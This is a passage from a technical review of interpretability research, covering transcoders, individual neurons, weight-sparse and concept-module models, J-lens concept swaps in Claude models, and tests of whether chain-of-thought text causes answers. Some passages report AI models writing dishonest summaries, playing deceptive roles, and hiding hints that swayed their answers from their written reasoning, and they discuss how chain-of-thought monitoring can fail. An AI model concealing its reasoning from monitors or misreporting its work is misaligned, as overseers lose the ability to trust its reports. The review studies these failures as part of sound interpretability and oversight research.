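Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, it produced a synonym in all three languages, though only at several times the normal strength. Jin and Harrasse's team looked for shared features in four models the size of GPT-2, which they trained on different mixtures of five languages. In each model, the middle layers relied more on features shared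 between languages than the first and last layers did, even when 90 percent of the training text was English. The same pattern appeared in Llama models with a billion parameters, but not in a tiny model with four layers. These results support the idea of shared features, but they come from measuring which features are active, which is weaker evidence than replacing them.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to image inputs in Gemma 3 4B, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. *DifFRACT* uses graphs to choose which features to change to overcome a model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. This worked more often than choosing features that tend to be active together, and it did less damage. But in the medium-sized Stable Diffusion model, the changes still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

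None of the language models in these transcoder studies has more than 4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. They estimate about 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text. Storage is another obstacle, since saving a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations from a billion tokens of text takes more than 130 terabytes.

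## Neurons and purpose-built models as alternatives to learned features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave reconstruction errors, learn different features in different training runs, and are expensive to train for large models. These problems may arise because the models lack clearly separate parts, or because a second network is used to describe them. Some researchers have therefore returned to studying a model's own neurons, while others train new models under constraints that make their workings easier to follow.

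### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Researchers largely gave up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the standard explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

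The essay's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring cases as it develops. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last cases would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata presents recursive generalization as a working hypothesis.

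Cammarata trained a new version of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99 to 100 percent of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. This suggests that the original architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons, but the finding would need to be tested separately in language models.

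In Qwen and Llama models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here x is the MLP's input, and g, u and w are learned vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Because u · x can have either sign, so can the activation a, and the neuron can push the output in two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these directions poles and counts them separately.

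In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The figures depend on which activations count and what qualifies as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, look similar, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

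### Goodfire's tests of individual neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports its main results for a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLPs consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To find out which activations matter, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

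They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, so two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

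AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The judge predicted strong activations token by token. These predictions undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to a ceiling on how much was recoverable.
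- **Input synthesis:** Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado. Simulation comes closest to testing causal faithfulness, because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model. The study also includes random directions as a baseline for the analysis of modes, which matters because partly random dictionaries had nearly matched trained SAEs on several measures.

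The results mostly concern each neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent, which Tigges and colleagues argue have most of the downstream influence. But predicting when one neuron fires does not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

A follow-up study gives an idea of how many neurons such an explanation would need. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the researchers allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

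| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

According to the follow-up, Goodfire's figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. A more efficient selection needs 12 percent. The model is still fairly sparse after these corrections, but a complete account of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large dense model.

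Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail in unfamiliar situations, where safety researchers especially need explanations. This problem already appeared in the error nodes of Haiku's attribution graph for a disguised harmful request.

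### Neurons compared with learned features

People disagree about neurons partly because some look at their inputs and others at their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a readable neuron is rarely the whole mechanism for recalling a fact.

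*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features read, write and activate almost exactly as a single neuron does. Only these features recurred across training runs, and the transcoder matched the MLP's response to small input changes only on these features. The other features represented additional concepts that people could interpret, but their weights stayed close to their random starting values. This suggests that some of the instability of learned features comes from the dictionaries rather than the model.

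Some evidence points the other way. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Many features of the small SAEs also appeared in all the larger ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the main directions of variation in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its most important neurons. Cammarata's diagnosis of InceptionV1 might also apply to AlexNet.

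Both sides may be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects it in the residual stream, where a model has much more need to compress information, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons are a sensible unit for describing what an MLP does, but researchers still need another way to describe what attention heads read from the residual stream.

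### From single neurons to groups

A causal explanation of a behaviour has to show how neurons work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important on the same prompts. They used 10 million prompts to find the groups and another 10 million to test them.

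One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating these neurons changed the next-token probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping only these six and another four that are active on many kinds of prompt, out of 86,016 neurons in the same layers, gave a median of 0.053. The six are therefore necessary and, with the other four, sufficient within those layers as long as the rest of the model stays intact.

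Individual neurons in a group can still be dispensable. On 100 prompts where the group passed both tests, one neuron alone recovered most of the effect, yet removing it while keeping the other five changed almost nothing. In another group, which copies words from the context, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons one at a time would have revealed the second mechanism but missed the first.

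Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the test prompts, compared with 3 percent for random groups. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a group that explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Among the explained prompts that Shilov and colleagues classified, common phrases accounted for 31.3 percent, while retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9 percent. The method changes neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so it misses steps that happen at earlier tokens.

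Some unexplained prompts may involve groups that the search missed. Still, describing most neurons is far from explaining most behaviour. If neurons are readable, researchers don't need to train a dictionary, but they still have to find and test the connections among the neurons.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make that work easier by training models with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

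For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the job with everything outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. In the task of closing a quoted string, two neurons in the first layer turn the opening quotation mark into two signals, one showing that there is a mark and the other showing whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark. Removing these few connections makes the model fail at this task.

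Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text, so the researchers correctly predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. This is strong evidence of causal faithfulness, because they used the explanation to predict an error on new inputs before anyone had looked for it.

Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of capability and simplicity, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

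*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similarly compact circuits in a small model built for testing interpretability methods. On 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness score of 0.95. These results show that some trained transformers have short, accurate explanations, at least for simple tasks.

### A model that predicts through named concepts

The company Guide Labs took a less restrictive approach in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in blocks of masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module between the transformer and the layer that calculates the logits. For each possible token y, the logit is

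logit(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here k is a weighted sum of the vectors for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. W_y is the output layer's vector for token y. The researchers used an automated system to label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the module to recognise them.

The researchers designed Steerling to meet the two conditions in their definition of faithfulness. The first, agreement, requires predicted changes to match actual changes. The second, validity, rules out altered states that training has not covered. Agreement is exact inside the module. For example, if a named concept contributes 2 to a token's logit, setting its activation there to zero lowers that logit by exactly 2. To meet the validity condition, they trained Steerling to fill in masked tokens, so researchers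 can mask part of a prompt to test its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

The three terms would add up to the right logit even if the concepts were useless, because ε is defined as the remainder. Training therefore has to push the model to use the concepts. After the main training stages, the concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the total size of the logit contributions, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts.

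The module also explains only the last step. If a concept for legal advice promotes the word "court", the formula gives the size of that effect but does not explain why the transformer activated the concept. The module makes up about 4 percent of the parameters, and the layers before it remain as hard to explain as those of an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

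To steer the model, the researchers added concept vectors in earlier layers, where the simple formula no longer predicts the effect. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts they tried never activated at any strength, because the model had never encountered such changes. After they included such changes in training, steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

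Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 percent. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the concept module. After training to follow instructions, Steerling fell further behind, averaging 33.6 percent on a different set of tests, against 55.4 percent for Llama 3 8B.

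To isolate the concept module's effect on performance, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of training compute. They conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays constant as models scale. This is encouraging, but the largest model in the study has only 8 billion parameters, and the smallest models may distort the trend because the module takes up most of their parameters.

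### From purpose-built models to frontier models

An explanation of Steerling or a weight-sparse model does not automatically apply to Claude or GPT. Madsen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models with nearly identical accuracy can work differently inside. Researchers can use a purpose-built model to find a candidate mechanism, but they still have to test it in the frontier model.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, so that they could carry over a change in an understandable part of the sparse model to the ordinary one. Their results were preliminary. Such maps need careful controls because a learned map can create the effect researchers are looking for, as happened with the parasite features.

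Alternatively, developers could build their most capable models with concept modules from the start. Steerling's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and could make a model rely more on unnamed concepts or change what the named ones represent. Developers would therefore need to check the concept labels again after training.

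## Swapping unspoken intermediate steps in Claude models

Researchers can also test for an unspoken step in an existing commercial model without training a feature dictionary or building a new kind of model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce et al., 2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These were no longer Anthropic's newest models when the paper appeared in July 2026, but they were far more capable than nearly all the models in the studies above. The 2025 attribution graph work had already shown that replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones changes Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about a state capital. The new study tested hundreds of such swaps, enough to estimate how often they work and look for patterns in the failures.

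Anthropic also published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and repeated the core experiments on an open model. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but the causal tests do not depend on that theory.

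### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older tool, takes an activation from an earlier layer and compares it with the stored token vectors, as the model itself does after its last layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W_U holds the stored token vectors, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities gives a ranked list of words. The list often makes sense in late layers but tends to be gibberish in earlier ones, which may represent the same concept along a different direction.

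The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation at layer ℓ would change the final vectors at the same position and at every later one. They then average these derivatives over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average covers every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards, in 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

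Averaging across texts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular text. Suppose moving the activation 0.01 along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The derivatives are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the lens associates that direction with "spider". If the same change raised the score in one text and lowered it equally in the other, the average would be zero.

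*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" tops the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, and then "legs" and "claws" replace it. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues made a broader comparison on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps. The J-lens recovered these steps more reliably than the logit lens on every set, though the margin was small on two. It also beat the tuned lens, which skips ahead to the answer because it is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question that leads to "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting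 the next token, but that doesn't matter for finding the steps before the answer.

### The J-space and the spider swap

At each layer, the lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction v, which is one row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a mixture of these directions in many ways. The researchers therefore consider only mixtures of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of all such mixtures. Any activation can be split into a J-space part, which is the nearest such mixture, and a remainder.

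In the layers where the lens gives sensible words, the J-space part explains at most 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. These layers run from roughly a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end, where the lens's word lists switch to the next word of output.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If c_s and c_t are the amounts of the source and target concepts, the new activation is

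h′ = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

Suppose an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The swap subtracts 4 units of the "spider" direction and adds 4 of the "ant" direction. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The researchers tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Sonnet 4.5 completed with 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up on the J-lens list in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model answered 6.

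This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the replacement value comes from the lens instead of from a run on another prompt. The lens also avoids one of the problems with learned maps, the parasite features that arose when researchers trained a map to make swaps succeed. It is built from ordinary text, without training on the questions used to test it.

Other swaps changed plans and choices. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light," so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another prompt, the model had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases. Nanda found this example especially convincing because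 the full stop at the end of the user's message carried the decision about switching, and there is no obvious reason for it to do so unless the model uses that decision later.

### How often the swaps work

Gurnee and colleagues tested this systematically on 50 factual questions that require two steps. They replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and checked whether the corresponding answer became the model's top prediction. It did in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, since an arbitrary disturbance would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new concept. However, every intermediate concept in the set was a single token, which suits the lens.

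A swap could also succeed by inserting the new answer directly, so that the model would not need to work out the number of legs. This could happen if the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. In Sonnet's successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model. If it had worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

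Nanda considers a subtler version of this worry. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general sense of "Frenchness" and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities, then add the two to get "Paris" without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the layer comparison counts against this too, because if the model worked this way, swapping the country should work no better than swapping the capital at any depth. But the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda tried with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The layer comparison therefore supports two-step reasoning across the Claude prompts as a group but does not establish it for each prompt.

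Another possibility is that the J-space is nothing special, and that any direction representing the concept would do. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of this probe usually explained only 10 to 15 percent of its variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

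| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 60 percent |
| J-space part of the probe | 61 percent |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 percent |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6 percent |

In the last row, the researchers changed the remainder but kept resetting the concept's J-space directions to their values from the unaltered run. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which apparently came from causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. The result supports more than a variable claim because it is evidence about the path by which the effect reaches the answer. As with sparse autoencoders, a small share of the variance can have a large effect.

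### What the failed swaps mean

A model with a general representation of France should use it to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This is better evidence that the answers rely on a common format than that they rely on a single stored copy. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the answers all draw on one shared representation, because editing one of several separate copies would have changed at most one answer. But the swap covered every position and a band of layers, so it would have altered several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

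The full test was less successful. Gurnee and colleagues used four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four concepts and four questions. They tested every ordered pair of concepts within a category on each of its questions, for a total of 192 swaps. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month and animal swaps fell in between, though animal swaps rarely worked. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. This suggests that the failed swaps had the right effect but were too weak, which fits the improvement at double strength. However, doubling the strength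 also moves the model further from its normal states, so the extra 25 successes are weaker evidence about what it ordinarily does.

The success of a swap depended heavily on how closely the original activation aligned with the concept's word direction. Countries aligned best and number words worst. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside some similar shared structure, along directions that do not match the number words.

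Longer names cause a related problem, because the J-lens has no direction for a word like "photosynthesis", only for fragments such as "phot". The researchers therefore developed a "template lens", which averages the activations just before a given word would naturally appear and contrasts them with those for other words. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, using this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not work. Across a larger set of questions, the J-lens did much worse as names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length, so at least some failures come from the tool. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer too early.

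A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step. The lens may have the wrong direction, the push may be too small, or the model may still reach the original answer by a second route, such as the direct link from Dallas to Austin in the 2025 graph. For the same reasons, 70 percent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet reasons in two steps.

### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

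Some of the most informative swaps had no effect. The researchers showed Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. Sonnet then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

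"Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list about equally often in all of these tasks, so someone who only read the list would have wrongly concluded that the model used this representation every time. Like a probe, the lens can detect a representation that the model isn't using.

In another experiment, Sonnet continued text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No count appeared in the J-space, and swapping the number directions did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared in the J-space, and mapping the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The model evidently represents the count in some form in every case, but the count appears in the J-space only when the question requires it.

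A concept's role can also depend on the layer. One sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. When the researchers ablated the "France" direction in the earlier J-space layers, Sonnet could still name the country. But when they asked it for a country the sentence did not describe, its average probability of naming the implied concept rose about fivefold across 63 such items. Ablating the direction in later layers made Sonnet less likely to name the concept, whether it was asked to name it or to avoid it. The earlier representation seems to help the model avoid a word, while the later one seems to help it say the word.

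To see what the J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position over a band of layers. They spared words that were among the ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero with the widest band, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Sonnet still did about as well at judging sentiment, extracting answers from a passage and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translation, analogies and writing sonnets.

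The affected and unaffected tasks do not divide neatly into reasoning and recall. Performance on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, also fell sharply, though many of the questions need only one fact. The method spares only words that are likely to come next, so part of the damage may come from removing words the model was already representing for use a little later. On school mathematics problems, the method harmed Sonnet's performance much less when the model could write out its working. The researchers think that written steps replace intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

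### Does the result follow from the method?

The lens selects directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, so some of the findings are unsurprising. In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, and swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it name rugby. The "rugby" direction was chosen for its tendency to produce that word, so this result is expected, at least for swaps close to the output. The spider swap is a stronger test because nothing in the construction of the "ant" direction favours the answer 6. To produce that answer, later layers must use the direction to represent an animal with a certain number of legs.

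Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, make the same kind of objection to a different result in another invited commentary. Gurnee and colleagues report that MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and that certain attention heads specialise in passing J-lens directions between positions. They see this as evidence of a shared hub. Butlin and colleagues reply that they would expect the lens to pick out directions with large internal effects, even if those directions have nothing else in common. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might reach the output by separate routes and barely interact. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they are not yet convinced that these form a unified structure.

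One experiment supports the structure without relying on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a blend of two country names as a single input token and varied the proportions. The activation tracked the proportions smoothly in early layers, but jumped to one country or the other from about the depth where the J-lens starts to give sensible words. Something changes in the model at that point, although the experiment does not show that a single workspace is responsible.

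Training may explain why the word directions work as well as they do. Nanda argues that a model needs a consistent way to store any concept that many circuits produce and use. For example, after reading "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" before it is clear whether the sport will be relevant. Many directions could store the concept, but training constantly rewards the model for producing the right words, so the shared direction is likely to drift towards the one that makes the model output the word. On this account, the J-lens approximates the model's working memory as a result of training, but there is no reason to expect an exact match.

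The researchers also used training to test the link between speech and silent reasoning. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles. They then evaluated it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise a search for software bugs in which the agent had invented a bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

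A second test, on deception in assigned roles, gave a less clear result. Ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase did not depend on the new training. In both tests, ablating directions for words such as "truth" might also make it harder for the model to write an honest admission, apart from any effect on its earlier reasoning.

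### Replications and limits

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which matters because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internals. The Gemma example in *J-Space* is more limited, since it reads out "spiders" but does not swap it. Other researchers can now run their own tests because Anthropic has released its code and helped set up a demonstration on open models. The method also needs little compute by the standards of this field. The J-lens outperformed the other two lenses with only ten text samples, and Nanda considers that amount of computation feasible on frontier models.

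Nanda expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses during safety audits, but also to miss important things and give many false positives. The errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept and also disturbs other things. Nanda also doubts that all the more detailed claims about the J-space's structure will hold in other models.

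Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several of the same limits. They cannot make sense of some word lists, and they do not know whether the first third of the model lacks this kind of content or whether the lens cannot read it. They have not found what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also cannot predict which tasks will use it, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. Even a clear list leaves out how the concepts relate, so a reader cannot tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" alone that the legs belong to the spider.

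The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested further tests of what the J-space is for. One suggestion led to a task in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction when unrelated words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

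### A variable or a mechanism?

In a longer calculation, "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its list in that order. The researchers then altered the intermediate values using ordinary activation differences instead of lens directions. Changing 21 affected the answer about 71 percent of the way through the model, and changing 42 did so at about 79 percent. These depths match those at which each number reached the top of the J-lens list.

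On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped the same new number into two different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the model towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case the model applied the operations that remained at that step, rather than just repeating or adjusting the inserted number. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also produced 70, or 21 × 3 + 7, so the model seems to represent the multiplication itself as a step it can carry out.

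These are unusually good tests of causal faithfulness because the explanation predicts a different number for each intervention. But the explanation does not cover the first addition. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model must combine them outside the J-space or in a form the lens cannot capture. Swapping 7 had only a partial effect. In an attribution graph with J-lens directions as nodes, most of the influence on the answer came through the unexplained remainder, and the researchers describe such graphs as much less complete than those built from feature dictionaries.

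Nanda distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the J-lens does only the first. The swaps strongly support the claim that Claude models often compute an unspoken intermediate concept and use it to reach an answer. For some two-step questions, they also show that the concept's influence passes mainly through the J-space. They do not explain how the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to 8, so they do not give a full mechanism even for that short prompt.

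## Tests of whether written reasoning causes the answer

The swap experiments on Claude examined steps that a model takes without writing them down. On harder problems, most capable models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that AI companies already read these passages to catch misbehaviour, although nobody has a good idea of how reliable this is.

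A chain of thought looks like a plain-English explanation of the model's answer. To judge how far to trust it, we need to know whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether the text matches the computation inside the model.

A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose someone asks a multiple-choice question and adds, "I think it's B." The model might write several arguments that all favour B, never mention the suggestion, and then base its answer on the arguments. Changing the arguments would change the answer, but the text omits the reason they all favour B. Or the model might settle on B immediately and then write, "The user thinks it's B, and I agree." This sentence mentions the influence, but deleting the sentence would not change the answer.

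An answer can also depend on text that doesn't describe how the model reached it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Pfau and colleagues that longer outputs may help partly by giving a model more computation, regardless of the words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying a one, but its attribution graph contained no such step.

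*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful only if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Among other requirements, the chain's steps must influence the conclusion, and the chain must disclose every critical cause. Each of the common tests checks only part of this standard.

### Hint tests

Researchers test disclosure by adding a hint to the prompt that could sway the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed models' answers but that the models' explanations left them out. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

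The natural measure is

disclosure rate = (answers that follow the hint and mention it) / (answers that follow the hint)

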